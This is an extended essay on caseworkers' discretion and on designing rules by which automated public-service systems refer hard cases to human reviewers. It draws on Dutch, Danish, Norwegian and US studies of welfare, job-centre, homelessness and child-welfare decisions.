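# What frontline discretion teaches about designing AI deferral to human judgment

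## What frontline discretion is and what it means for an AI to defer

Discretion is a frontline worker's freedom, by law or in practice, to choose among courses of action in a case. Caseworkers, the public employees who deal directly with people and decide on their benefits, services or obligations, use it every day in welfare, employment, housing and child protection. Some agencies now automate routine decisions and leave the rest to people. Deferral means that an automated system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it.

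Suppose a mother claims child benefit for a son who has spent most of the past year at his grandmother's. A caseworker meets her, reads the form, asks why the boy's school is in another town, and hears about the grandmother. She then has to decide whether he still belongs to his mother's household. She might ask for a letter from the school, or pay and check again in the spring. Now suppose the same claim goes to a computer, which takes the boy's birth and address from the population register. The register still lists him at his mother's address, and because no field is empty, the computer pays. If he had been born abroad, with no usable record of the birth, the computer would have sent the claim to an official.

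This mother is fictional, but the arrangement is roughly that of Dutch child benefit, which Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens describe in *Automated Discretion* (2020). In 2014 the computer made 77% of the decisions. Civil servants decided a claim if the system had tagged it as possible fraud, or if it had an international side and the database held too little about it. Those two tests were the deferral rule, which determines which cases the system decides and which go to a person. A claim that the rule sends to a person is a referred case, and one that the system decides without a person's judgment is an automated case. If the grandmother's part in the boy's life should have counted, his mother's claim was a missed case, which is an automated case that needed human judgment but that the deferral rule did not refer.

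Designing or auditing such a division of work raises two questions. The first is which caseworker judgments a deferral rule can catch and which it loses. The second is whether, when hard cases go to people, accountability (roughly, the duty to explain a decision to a body that can impose consequences) becomes concentrated in one person or diluted among those who review, design and manage.

### Why rules leave room for judgment

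The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of frontline discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers deal with people face to face and have wide discretion over what those people receive or suffer. Lipsky called these workers street-level bureaucrats and argued that their combined decisions and routines effectively are the policy their agencies carry out.

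Lipsky argues that better rules cannot eliminate discretion, because some situations are too complicated for a set format. No police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Other situations call for a response to the particular person, and the public wants that response. People would like criminal sentences to be uniform, for example, but also to fit the circumstances of the offence. Adding rules can even increase discretion. American welfare regulations were so extensive, and changed so often, that workers could follow little beyond the basic conditions of eligibility and enforced the rest selectively. Many terms in such regulations are also vague, so somebody has to decide whether an applicant is "employable".

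The workers Lipsky describes are also pressed for time. They are supposed to respond to individuals, but their caseloads force them to process people in bulk, so they invent categories and shortcuts to get through the day. Some of these are benign, while others amount to favouritism or stereotyping. A patient expert with an hour for each claim is therefore the wrong baseline for judging an automated system.

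Frontline workers can also have much more discretion in practice than on paper. Lipsky's best example comes from the hospitals of the US Veterans Administration, which for a long time could treat outpatients only if they needed tests before an expected admission. Few of the people on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted. When the administration began to permit outpatient care, one hospital's new outpatient programme took in 148 patients in five months, while its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved straight from the list to the programme. Lipsky infers that doctors had been using the exception to treat people as they thought right. A model trained on that hospital's earlier records would have learned that these patients were awaiting admission, when many were probably just receiving outpatient care.

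For *Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, Maynard-Moody and Musheno (2003) collected frontline workers' stories about their own decisions. Most research had treated such workers as state agents, who apply policy with some latitude that superiors try to control. In the stories, workers explained their decisions by describing who the person in front of them was, what that person deserved, and how they then dealt with the rules. Maynard-Moody and Musheno call this the citizen-agent narrative. In the child benefit claim, a state agent would ask whether the boy's address satisfies the regulation, while a citizen agent would ask what sort of mother this is and what would be fair to her. A deferral rule based only on the regulation would leave out the citizen agent's questions.

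A worker who acts as a citizen agent does not always act in the citizen's favour, since judging worth means finding some people unworthy. Maynard-Moody and Musheno insist in *'Playing the rules'* (2022, first printed in 2015) that workers also remain state agents, with the responsibility that goes with state power over others. They also think "discretion" is too thin a word for what shapes these judgments. In the new edition of *Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, they add a knowledge-agent narrative, in which workers appeal to professional training and to what they have learned in the field. All of this rests on stories, which are good evidence of how workers justify decisions but weaker evidence of what caused them.

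In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2017) examines how frontline work changes the people who do it. He spent eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States, where clients applied for food stamps, public housing or help with heating bills. The staff had to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to each client's needs, but they could seldom be all of these at once, because time spent with one family left less for everyone else waiting. Zacka argues that workers cope by narrowing their idea of the job. An indifferent worker sticks to procedure, a caregiver devotes time to a few clients, and an enforcer looks for abuse. Only three hours into his first day, Zacka himself told a furious man with two children that he was just doing his job. Workers of all three types may be honest, skilled and within the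 rules, which makes the narrowing hard to spot.

The philosopher Alex Sager (2018), in *Book Review*, doubts how far findings from one agency apply to prisons or immigration offices. He adds that a narrowed outlook may be a rational response to an underfunded and unjust organisation, in which case it is the organisation that needs repair. Both points matter for deferral because the reviewer, the person who receives and decides referred cases, is also a frontline worker. Zacka's fieldwork cannot show whether automation would ease the pressure on her by taking away the routine claims or increase it by leaving her only the troublesome ones.

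### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people over to machines. Parts of the Dutch state had already begun to do so. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in two agencies, one for student grants and one for traffic fines, and named its stages.

The grants office began as a street-level bureaucracy. Officials knew many of the students and set each grant by their own judgment. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions, but each step it automated forced it to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s an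 official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Under a detailed law of 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 the office moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which students enter their own data and the staff build, maintain and link systems instead of handling cases.

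Discretion passes to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into a decision tree. They must decide what its vague terms mean before any claimant appears. The designers of the student grants system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects everyone whose claim the program handles, not just one caseworker's clients.

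Bovens and Zouridis see real gains in this change, since an official at a counter can no longer reduce someone's grant for sewing, but they worry about rigidity. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the prosecutor. Under the automated scheme, the law no longer allowed this reduction. They limit their claim to "decision-making factories", large agencies that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and make no prediction for teaching, nursing or policing. They expect the change to come most easily where the law has an if/then form. Law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to program.

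The shift has since gone a long way in the factories. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer decides about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year, and that fraud-risk rules set the others aside for an official. They also found that the decision rules in both the tax and the child benefit systems were virtually untraceable, even for IT experts, because programmers had added to old software for years. So discretion has moved to the designers, and their successors cannot always find out how the designers used it.

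Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that staff in system-level bureaucracies still had freedom to interpret, and that the technology had hidden this freedom rather than moved it. Caseworkers who cannot change the computer's answer directly can sometimes influence it through the data they enter. In *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, a systematic literature review written as a master's thesis, Luo (2024) concludes that the move from street level to system level remains largely theoretical, with limited empirical support, and that agencies which depend heavily on human judgment may never complete it. Zacka had already warned against overstating the speed and reach of the change, and noted that reforms had widened frontline discretion in some agencies. The Dutch percentages are strong evidence for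 taxes and child benefit, but they cannot be extended to child protection.

Zouridis and colleagues observe that where people still decide, they handle only the cases the system rejects, so the software has already chosen which citizens will get human judgment. That choice is discretionary, and people used to make it. On Zacka's first day, a case manager whose client had not shown up told him to send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to see a case manager, which made him a gatekeeper. A deferral rule does the same job, but it cannot look at the people in the room as Zacka could. Zacka also observes that ethical questions are not labeled and that someone has to notice them first, yet a deferral rule has to pick out the cases that need judgment before anyone has exercised any.

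### Deferral, advice, sign-off and appeal

People often describe different arrangements as having "a human in the loop". Four of them need separate names because a person sees different cases in each.

| Arrangement | Cases a person sees | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Every case | Decides, with a score or recommendation in view |
| Sign-off | Every case | Approves or rejects the system's output |
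| Deferral | Only those the deferral rule refers | Decides them, while the system decides the others alone |
| Appeal | Only those in which someone complains | Reconsiders a decision that already stands |

The Dutch grants office first used sign-off, then appeal. In the early 1980s, officials were formally responsible for every grant but in practice just pressed a button. After 1986, an application reached a person only if the student lodged a formal objection. Child benefit and income tax use deferral.

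Sign-off and advice differ in whether the person forms her own judgment, which depends more on her time and information than on her title. Appeal and deferral both leave most cases to the machine, but they differ in who or what must detect a problem. In an appeal system, this falls to claimants, who may not know that the decision was mistaken, or may keep quiet because, as Lipsky observed of welfare clients, demanding their rights risks antagonising the people they depend on. Under deferral, the system must detect the problem before it decides.

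Agencies combine these four arrangements. A claimant can usually object to an automated decision, so an agency that uses deferral usually also allows appeal. A reviewer who sees the model's recommendation on a referred case is receiving advice. If she only has time to click to approve it, the agency is using sign-off, even if it calls the arrangement something else.

### Three senses of "hard case"

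Deferral is usually meant to give machines the easy cases and people the hard ones. Zouridis and colleagues report that the Dutch systems treat a case as easy if the computer can fit the facts straightforwardly under the rules, and officials process the hard ones. Whether a case is hard therefore depends on the software. A birth abroad may be simple to a person who can read the certificate, but the child benefit system refers it to an official because the data are missing or because programming the law on it would cost too much.

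A case can be hard because it is uncertain for the model, either because the data are incomplete or because the model cannot determine which answer is correct. It can also be hard because the values involved are contested, so that informed people who agree on all the facts still disagree about what to do. The Dutch grants officials met such cases when they had to decide whether a student's parents were "unwilling" to contribute. Or it can be hard because the consequences are grave, as when a family will go without heating if the agency refuses fuel assistance.

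A case can be contested or grave without being uncertain. A system that applies the rule as written will certainly refuse a fuel claim that lacks one required document, even though this may be the gravest decision the office makes that week. The claim for the boy at his grandmother's is contested, but the computer paid it without registering any uncertainty. A deferral rule that refers cases when a model's confidence is low will therefore reach contested or grave cases only when they are also uncertain. Fraud flags pick out claimants whom the agency suspects, and those are not necessarily the claimants whose circumstances most need a hearing.

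### What evidence from advice systems can support

Much of the evidence on how caseworkers and algorithms work together comes from advice systems, in which a person decides every case with an algorithm's score in front of them. The findings about how people weigh recommendations apply fairly directly to deferral if the reviewer of a referred case also sees a recommendation. Bovens and Zouridis cite an early finding by Groothuis and Svensson that most errors occurred where an expert system gave civil servants incomplete support, because they then relied on it too heavily. A reviewer is in a similar position, since she receives a case because the system could not finish it.

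Records from advice systems, unlike those from pure deferral systems, include a human judgment on every case. An auditor can therefore also use them to test a proposed deferral rule, by applying the rule to the old files and counting how many overrides (human decisions that depart from the system's recommendation) fall among the cases it would have automated.

The rate at which people catch errors when a system advises them does not carry over to a system that defers to them. A caseworker who is shown a score still opens every file, and she may ask about the school in another town. Under deferral, nobody opens an automated case, so evidence that caseworkers correct bad recommendations has no bearing on mistakes in the cases they never see. In studies of advice, people also handle ordinary and difficult claims together, whereas a reviewer under deferral gets only the claims that the rule has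 picked out and may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. We cannot tell from these studies whether that makes her more careful or more suspicious.

The Dutch agencies do practise deferral, but the study of them by Zouridis and colleagues excludes artificial intelligence. It describes both systems as calculations that feed data into fixed formulas. A formula cannot produce a result when a required value is missing, and that gap can trigger the referral. A trained model can still return an answer, sometimes with high confidence, for a claim unlike any in its training data.

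## Finding out what caseworkers judge before automating their work

Neither the written policy nor the old case files give a reliable account of what caseworkers decide. A designer who plans to automate part of a caseworker's job will probably start from them, because both are easy to obtain and a trained model needs the files anyway.

Danish law, for example, sorts people on cash benefits mainly into two "match groups". Group 2.2 is for people who could take a full-time job within three months, and group 2.3 is for people who have problems beyond unemployment and need other help first. People in group 2.2 must apply for at least two jobs a week, and if they don't, their job centre caseworker is supposed to have their payments stopped for a while. A person's recorded group can differ from the caseworker's judgment, even though these rules look easy to program. *We Would Never Write That Down*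 (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a man in group 2.2 who had not worked for eight years. His caseworker thought the classification was plainly wrong but could not move him to 2.3 without medical documentation, which was missing. A model trained on such files would learn that people like him are ready for work.

Computer scientists on the same research project ran into this problem when they tried to predict long-term unemployment for the municipality. They needed to know why people had moved between match groups and whether a case had ended with a job, but the most common recorded reason for leaving a group was "other" or "change to other match group".

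Political decisions also move people between groups. Denmark once had five categories for unemployed people on cash benefits and now has two, and a government strategy aimed to move another 20,700 recipients from group 2.3 towards group 2.2. A person's recorded group may therefore change even though her situation hasn't.

### Sitting beside the caseworker

The most direct way to find out what caseworkers judge is to watch them and ask. Researchers did this on a large scale at Nav, Norway's labour and welfare agency. By law, anyone who asks Nav for help finding work has a right to a written assessment of their prospects and needs, which determines how much help they get. Since 2018, a profiling tool with fixed rules has suggested a level of help. A new jobseeker picks the description that fits her best from a list of ten, confirms her last job, and answers yes or no to two questions, one about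 health problems and one about other obstacles such as language or family circumstances. The tool adds data from the employment register and proposes one of three profiles. A woman who reports trouble with Norwegian gets the same profile as one who reports an illness, which is that Nav should assess her capacity for work. If she reports neither, and has an education and a recent job, the tool classes her as mostly able to look after herself.

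*Navs profileringsverktøy og Nav-veiledernes behovsvurderinger* (Andresen and Volckmar-Eeg, 2023) examines what caseworkers do after that. Two researchers spent two weeks at each of two Oslo offices and briefly visited a third office elsewhere. They interviewed 55 caseworkers and managers. They also sat beside 26 of them while they prepared for a client meeting, and again afterwards while they wrote it up and set the level of help. The researchers asked them to explain what they were doing and why. They went through as many as ten clients with some, and one client's whole history with others. The researchers did not attend the meetings, partly for the clients' sake, so they know the clients only through the caseworkers' accounts.

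Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, compare the casework they observed to a detective's search for clues. Caseworkers looked through several sources and made many small judgments about what a detail meant in context. They often did not document the reasoning that guided their search. A client may therefore receive the written assessment she is legally entitled to, with no record of how the caseworker reached it.

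Caseworkers start using discretion well before they make a decision, which matters for automation. A caseworker might notice that a man has changed jobs every few months, look up an old note to find out why, and then agree with the level of help the tool suggested. An auditor who only compared her decision with the tool's would conclude that she had added nothing.

The same project later built an AI prototype that summarises a client's records and points out warning signs and missing information. *Menneske og maskin* (Andresen and Nygaard, 2026) describes testing it with four focus groups of caseworkers, who largely found it useful because they spend so much time piecing together information from different systems. They also wanted to see its sources and be able to overrule it. A tool like this could spare them a lot of searching, but it can only summarise what somebody has written down.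 It would also take over some of the work of choosing what counts as a clue, which is where the earlier fieldwork found much of the caseworkers' judgment.

### Asking about decisions in general and about one client

A second Danish study gives a reason not to stop at interviews and workshops, as most organisations will be tempted to do because they are cheaper than weeks of observation. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from various public services. In groups, the caseworkers discussed four decisions about a fictional client, a 40-year-old with two children, an education in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression. Each caseworker then voted on whether an algorithm could make each decision, could advise on it, or should do neither.

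Many of the caseworkers saw deciding whether to request medical documentation as almost a standard step. Nine were content to let an algorithm decide, 14 wanted advice from one, and nobody rejected both options. They were more wary about moving the client to a less demanding internship after a health evaluation. One would have let an algorithm decide, 13 wanted advice, and seven wanted neither.

Flügge and colleagues then interviewed job-placement staff about real clients and found that the "simple" decision was more complicated. One caseworker had recently met a new client in a psychiatric hospital, shortly before discharge. She would normally start by getting the medical record, but in some such cases the doctors have not finished the diagnosis, and the client may not know how much of the unemployment is due to the illness. Other clients have lost their jobs because the company shrank or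 they quarrelled with the boss, and their medical records may be irrelevant. Some clients also take a request for records as a sign of distrust, which makes it harder to work with them afterwards. So the caseworker has to decide both whether and when to ask.

Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, oversimplify their work when they think about it in the abstract. That is probably right, but some of the difference between the interviews and the workshop may come from who was answering, since the interviewees all worked in job placement and only nine or ten of the workshop's participants had experience of job centres. The votes also reflect more than how much judgment a decision takes. Medical evidence costs the job centre money and managers have to approve it, so caseworkers liked the idea of an algorithm that would back their request. A designer would have been wrong to read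 all nine votes as permission to automate.

The interviews and nine hours of observation also showed how much caseworkers depend on each other. The computer system registers each decision as one person's act, but a caseworker builds on colleagues' notes, doctors' reports and the views of whoever runs the internship, and she asks for advice when she gets stuck. Interviewing her alone would miss part of the judgment behind the decision.

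### What caseworkers keep out of the file

Petersen and colleagues spent four weeks, spread over seven months, in a large job centre in the Copenhagen region. They followed seven caseworkers through their workdays, including lunch, and interviewed each after a day of observation. They found that the caseworkers had a second set of categories, which they used only in conversation. The caseworkers divided both match groups into "light" and "heavy" clients, and spoke of the "best" 2.2s, or of the "coming" 2.3s who were still waiting for their papers. A heavy 2.2 was someone who officially could work but in the caseworkers' opinion could not, or not soon.

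These words helped to decide which caseworker took which client. One caseworker who ran a course in job skills invited only the "best 2.3s", because they were most likely to need those skills soon. Another had a heavy 2.2, whom Petersen and colleagues call Lene, who seemed to struggle to get up in the morning. The law required her to make two applications a week. The caseworker asked for two in a fortnight and did not report her for sanctions, believing that a sanction would push her over the edge and achieve nothing.

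The caseworkers kept their private categories out of clients' files because clients have a right to read them, and few would like to see themselves described as "heavy". They also feared that outsiders would mistake a working shorthand for a judgement of someone's character, and that a label would outlast the behaviour behind it. One caseworker had taken over a client whom a colleague described as aggressive, and did not find him aggressive at all.

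These are decent reasons, but a woman whom the team privately considers "heavy" may lose a place on the course because of that label, and she cannot dispute it if she never sees it. The caseworkers also had motives besides protecting clients. They knew that researchers were developing AI for their office, they disliked the idea of predicting people's futures, and it suited them that the system lacked the information to do so. We cannot infer from seven people in one job centre, speaking under those conditions, how much caseworkers elsewhere leave out. Flügge and colleagues observed Danish caseworkers who left one another written notes about a client's depression or quick temper, so a designer has to find out what caseworkers record in the office where the system will be used.

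A model might still pick up some of the unwritten labels, because the files record how long a client has been out of work and who their previous caseworkers were. Job centre staff already consult the list of caseworkers when they take over a case, since they know what type of client each colleague deals with. A model with access to the same list could learn to treat people as heavy even if nobody had recorded that label. Petersen and colleagues doubt that such proxies would be accurate, because nobody knows whether caseworkers regard everyone who has been out of work for years as heavy. No proxy could replace what a caseworker notices in person, such as a smell of alcohol.

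What caseworkers do write down can be misleading too. Flügge and colleagues interviewed a caseworker whose client had used cannabis for several years and wanted to start treatment. Neither the drug use nor the treatment was legal grounds for excusing her from looking for work, but the caseworker excused her anyway by registering her as on sick leave until their next meeting. The file therefore lists sickness as the reason, when the caseworker had actually judged that she could not manage treatment and job applications at once.

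Software can distort the record further. In *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), Jennifer Raso studied Ontario caseworkers who had to fit people into SAMS, the province's software for managing social assistance cases. When a caseworker chooses an entry for the result it will produce, the entry is better evidence about the program than about the client.

Free-text notes are usually richer than coded fields. Saxena, Moon and colleagues argue that the detailed narratives child-welfare workers write are a more credible source on their dealings with families than other administrative data. Transcripts of child-welfare meetings can capture reasoning that is never written in a file. But caseworkers write their notes knowing that a client, a manager or a court may read them, and the Danish job centre shows how much they may leave out as a result.

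### Separating habit from discretion in the records

Fieldwork reaches a few dozen caseworkers at best, while statistical analysis can cover thousands of decisions, though only through what somebody recorded about them. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) uses records of homeless services in St. Louis, Missouri, from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers had no formula for deciding who got which kind of help and relied on their own judgment. (Researchers have since studied when overrides happen in St. Louis, but in those years there was no official score to override.) The analysis centres on emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is the more intensive of the two services and generally does more to keep households from becoming homeless again.

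Pokharel and colleagues start from Lipsky's observation that overloaded workers use shortcuts to get through their caseloads. If caseworkers in St. Louis did this, a very simple model should reproduce their routine decisions, and the decisions it fails to reproduce should be those where they used discretion.

Pokharel and colleagues chose short decision trees for the simple model. A decision tree is a set of yes/no questions about a household, and each path through the questions ends in a prediction. They limited the trees to four levels, trained them on 70% of the records, and tested them on the rest. The records held 34 facts about each household, such as age, income and disability. The tree for transitional housing is almost simple enough for a caseworker to memorize. It picks households headed by a man with an income of $666.50 or less if he is under 23 or has called the homelessness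 hotline before, and households headed by a woman under 19.

To measure how well a model predicts, they used the AUC, which stands for "area under the curve" and has a fairly intuitive meaning. Take one household at random from those that got transitional housing and one from those that did not. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher score to the household that got it, with a tie counting as half:

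AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the score of the household that received the service and s₀ is the score of the one that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures how well a model ranks households, regardless of the cutoff between yes and no, so an AUC of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of the predictions are right.

The short trees reached an AUC of 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. Pokharel and colleagues then trained a far more complex model on the same facts, one that adds up the results of a hundred or more trees. It reached 0.95 for shelter and 0.94 for transitional housing. For shelter, the short tree therefore misranks roughly one pair of households in four, and the complex model about one in twenty.

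Next they gave each household the service that the short trees predicted most confidently and compared it with what the caseworker had chosen. Of 12,546 decisions, 9,481 agreed with the prediction. The other 3,065, almost a quarter, did not, and these are the decisions that Pokharel and colleagues count as discretionary. In 688 of them a household got transitional housing when the trees had predicted shelter. In 749 it was the other way round. (The rest involved two other services.)

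To see which households the caseworkers had singled out, Pokharel and colleagues gave every household a vulnerability score, modelled on a questionnaire that American homeless services later used to set priorities. They compared the 688 households that had moved up with 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households for which the trees had predicted shelter, and made the equivalent comparison for the 749 that had moved down. Both sets were clearly less vulnerable than the random groups. Caseworkers tended to stick to the usual choice for the most vulnerable households.

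They also estimated how much each household stood to gain from the better service:

benefit = P(return to homelessness | shelter) − P(return to homelessness | transitional housing)

The 688 households that had moved up had a larger estimated benefit than the random groups, so the caseworkers seem to have given the extra places to people who could use them, even without seeing such estimates. The average benefit of the 749 households that had moved down was at the 34th percentile of the random groups, so they had about as much to lose as households chosen at random. Caseworkers who were good at choosing whom to move down would have picked households with little to lose, so only the upward moves are evidence of skill. Pokharel and colleagues read the downward moves more favorably, as a sign that caseworkers moved people down without doing much damage.

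Even there, the estimates call for some caution, because they come from a model of recorded facts and cannot account for anything a caseworker knew but did not record. Agencies' funding also depended on keeping households out of homelessness, so choosing people who were likely to do well may have served the agency as much as the household.

### What the simple tree fails to predict

Pokharel and colleagues in effect define discretion as the decisions that a short decision tree predicts incorrectly. A deeper tree would probably fit better and count fewer decisions as discretion, even though the caseworkers' decisions would be the same. The figure of 3,065 therefore depends partly on how simple the researchers required the tree to be.

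The mismatches also have different causes. In some, a caseworker will have weighed up a family's situation and made an exception. In others, she may have known something the database had no field for, or there may have been no transitional place free that day. Some households may have met with prejudice. Some decisions could have gone either way, depending on who was on duty. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo call this last kind of variation noise in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, and trace it to ambiguous information and criteria that leave a lot to discretion. Both were common in homelessness casework before 2014.

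For shelter, the complex model raises the figure from 0.76 to 0.95. Pure noise can't be predicted, so many of the departures from the simple rule must follow patterns in the recorded facts. Much of what looks like case-by-case discretion must have been fairly regular, and a machine could learn to imitate it. This is the study's strongest result, and it qualifies the lesson of the Danish fieldwork by showing that records may preserve the pattern of decisions even when they omit the reasons.

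The high AUC does not show that the pattern is a good one. Pokharel and colleagues take it as reassurance about procedural justice, since it suggests that caseworkers treated similar households alike, but a prejudice that caseworkers apply consistently is just as predictable as a sound policy. The AUC also covers all households together, so it does not show how well the complex model does on the 3,065 mismatches alone. One of the 34 facts is how long the household waited. If people usually wait longer for transitional housing than for a shelter bed, the waiting time partly reveals which one the household got, and the AUC overstates how well the model captures caseworkers' judgment.

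The 9,481 decisions that agreed with the short trees need the same scrutiny. A caseworker may have thought hard about a family and ended up with the usual choice, as the imaginary caseworker at Nav did. These decisions may also be biased. The simple rules favour men for transitional housing, and Pokharel and colleagues suggest this may be because more men had problems such as addiction or disability. But if the cause was a prejudice that most caseworkers shared, the tree would have learned it as part of the rule, and it would not appear among the discretionary decisions. So a case isn't safe to automate just because the decision matched the tree. Referring the most vulnerable households to a person would not have been enough either, because caseworkers tended to make their exceptions for the less vulnerable ones.

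### Making an inventory of judgments

Since fieldwork and statistics fail in different places, a designer needs both. The result should be an inventory, meaning a list of the judgments that caseworkers make, with the evidence behind each and the trace it leaves. Four entries based on the Danish studies might look like this:

| Official question | What the caseworker judges | Where she finds the evidence | What the file shows |
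|---|---|---|---|
| Is he ready for work? | Whether a man who has been out of work for eight years could hold a job | His history and her meetings with him | Group 2.2, because medical papers are missing |
| Must she apply for jobs? | Whether she can do that and start treatment for cannabis use | Conversation with her | Sick leave |
| Should we request medical records? | Whether asking now would cost the client's trust | How the meetings have gone | A request, or none |
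| Who gets a place on the course? | Who is close enough to work to gain from it | Her own impressions and colleagues' talk | Group 2.3 for those she invites and those she does not |

The following procedure, which combines the methods above, would produce such a list. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Follow claims from start to finish.** Note each point at which the caseworker could have done something else, including the points at which she chose to wait or to look further. The policy will not list most of these. Danish caseworkers stressed the importance of timing, for example, which their legal framework leaves largely open.

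2. **Sit with caseworkers as they handle real cases, and ask for their reasons on the spot.** At Nav, two researchers needed two weeks for each office. Choose teams that work differently. One of the Oslo offices had a special team for new clients, while the other expected its teams to deal with clients at every level of need. Talk to the colleagues whom caseworkers turn to for advice as well.

3. **Give several caseworkers the same file separately and have them think aloud.** Kleipoedszus (2024) combined a decision exercise with thinking aloud to study 24 social workers who had experience in safeguarding children, and found that they often rated the risk higher as information accumulated. When caseworkers disagree, their spoken reasons help to show whether they noticed different facts or weighed the same facts differently. Some of them should get the same file again a few weeks later, with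 the names changed. If a caseworker then contradicts her earlier decision and can give no reason for it, the difference is probably noise.

4. **Fit a short tree to past decisions and use it to choose cases for discussion.** Draw a sample of the decisions it gets wrong and another of those it gets right, and go through both with caseworkers. Ask whether each decision involved a judgment, an unrecorded fact, a shortage of places or a slip. Few people will volunteer that they were prejudiced, so compare the decisions across groups of clients as well.

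5. **Ask clients.** All of these studies see clients mainly through caseworkers or through records. Petersen and colleagues point out that clients might describe themselves in quite different words. A client may also know of a fact that would have changed the decision and that nobody asked about.

6. **Fill in the table, and mark what caseworkers refuse to record and why.** The entries should describe kinds of judgment and never named clients, so that a designer can learn that "heavy" exists as a category without attaching it to anyone. Repeat the exercise when the rules or the software change, because caseworkers will change what they enter.

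7. **Agree beforehand that managers will not use the inventory to discipline staff.** The caseworker who registered her client as on sick leave told researchers about it. She would have been unwise to tell an auditor who reported to her manager, and the inventory would then have listed the case as an illness.

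## Sorting the judgments a deferral rule can catch from those it loses

For each judgment in the inventory, a designer can ask whether the system could tell from the data it receives that the case needs a person. Recognizing that need is easier than deciding the case. A computer may be unable to work out whether a boy still belongs to his mother's household, but it can send her claim to someone who will ask, as long as something in the data distinguishes it from an ordinary claim.

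In the child benefit example, nothing in the data set the boy's claim apart, because his register entry looked like any other. A deferral rule uses only the data, so if two claims have identical data, it must refer both or neither, unless it picks claims at random. The rule could catch the case of the boy at his grandmother's by referring every claim with an unremarkable address, but then officials would be back to reading nearly every claim.

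Whether a deferral rule can catch a caseworker's judgment depends on what she bases it on. She may weigh recorded facts differently from the system, know a fact that nobody recorded, or learn something only by meeting people, such as whether an informant is credible. She may also have to choose between values when there is no single right answer, or conclude that a rule should not apply to the person in front of her. These five kinds of judgment are easiest to tell apart when caseworkers discuss a real case aloud.

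### Caseworkers and a risk score in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses such discussions from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers review new reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. (Child welfare agencies call these reports "referrals", a term unrelated to referral by a machine.) The county filmed 52 meetings and properly saved 41 of the recordings, whose transcripts cover 207 reports.

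Some randomly chosen teams could also look up a risk score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculated the score from 460 predictors, drawn from records of the family's earlier contact with child protection and its public benefits. The score ranked children by the chance that the authorities would remove them from home within two years. That chance was below 5% for scores under 9, and 35% for a score of 20. The caseworkers had the new report and the parents' criminal records, neither of which the model used. They were supposed to discuss the report and form a view before looking at the score, and they were free to disregard it, so this was an advice system.

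The caseworkers spent an average of about 12 minutes on a report, with a range of one to 40 minutes. Most reports were ambiguous. Informants left out important details, or a divorcing parent made accusations that were hard to verify. When the score agreed with the team's view, someone would remark that it sounded about right, and they moved on.

Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One team that could not decide on a complicated report looked up the score, an 8, and took it to mean that the tool's assessment was as uncertain as their own. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third called such scores useless. Teams had to decide whether to investigate, and a mid-range score didn't favor either choice. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate at each score, so a team could have agreed on a level of risk that warranted an investigation,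 but Eiermann and colleagues never saw one do this. The caseworkers were also wrong to read a 12 as a toss-up. The scale divides children into twenty equal groups by predicted risk, and even at a score of 20, about two in three were expected to stay at home.

When the score contradicted their decision, the caseworkers usually kept the decision and explained the score away. They said the tool relied too much on a family's past and could not account for a recent crisis such as a divorce. They suspected that it gave too much weight to certain facts, especially alcohol. In one case the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team assumed the score did not reflect this.

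The caseworkers also said the tool lacked context. They trusted a nurse or a police officer more than a parent in a custody fight. They knew what help a family could get elsewhere, and where a child actually slept under a complicated custody arrangement. They could see that some facts were worse in combination, such as drinking and driving. They had a sense of what to expect from a child of a certain age, or from a parent under strain.

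Some of these explanations were mistaken. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

Eiermann and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted the decisions, using a logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βs

Here p is the probability that the team chose to investigate and s is the score. If caseworkers investigated high-scoring reports more often, β would be clearly above zero. The estimate was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72, so there was no significant link. But the estimate is imprecise. Based on its 95% confidence interval, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about a sixth to about three times the odds at a score of 1.

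Eiermann and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the scores seldom changed anyone's mind. The lack of a clear link between the scores and the caseworkers' conclusions also suggests that the caseworkers were mostly responding to facts the model didn't use. If both had been based on the same facts, they would have been linked even if nobody had looked at the scores.

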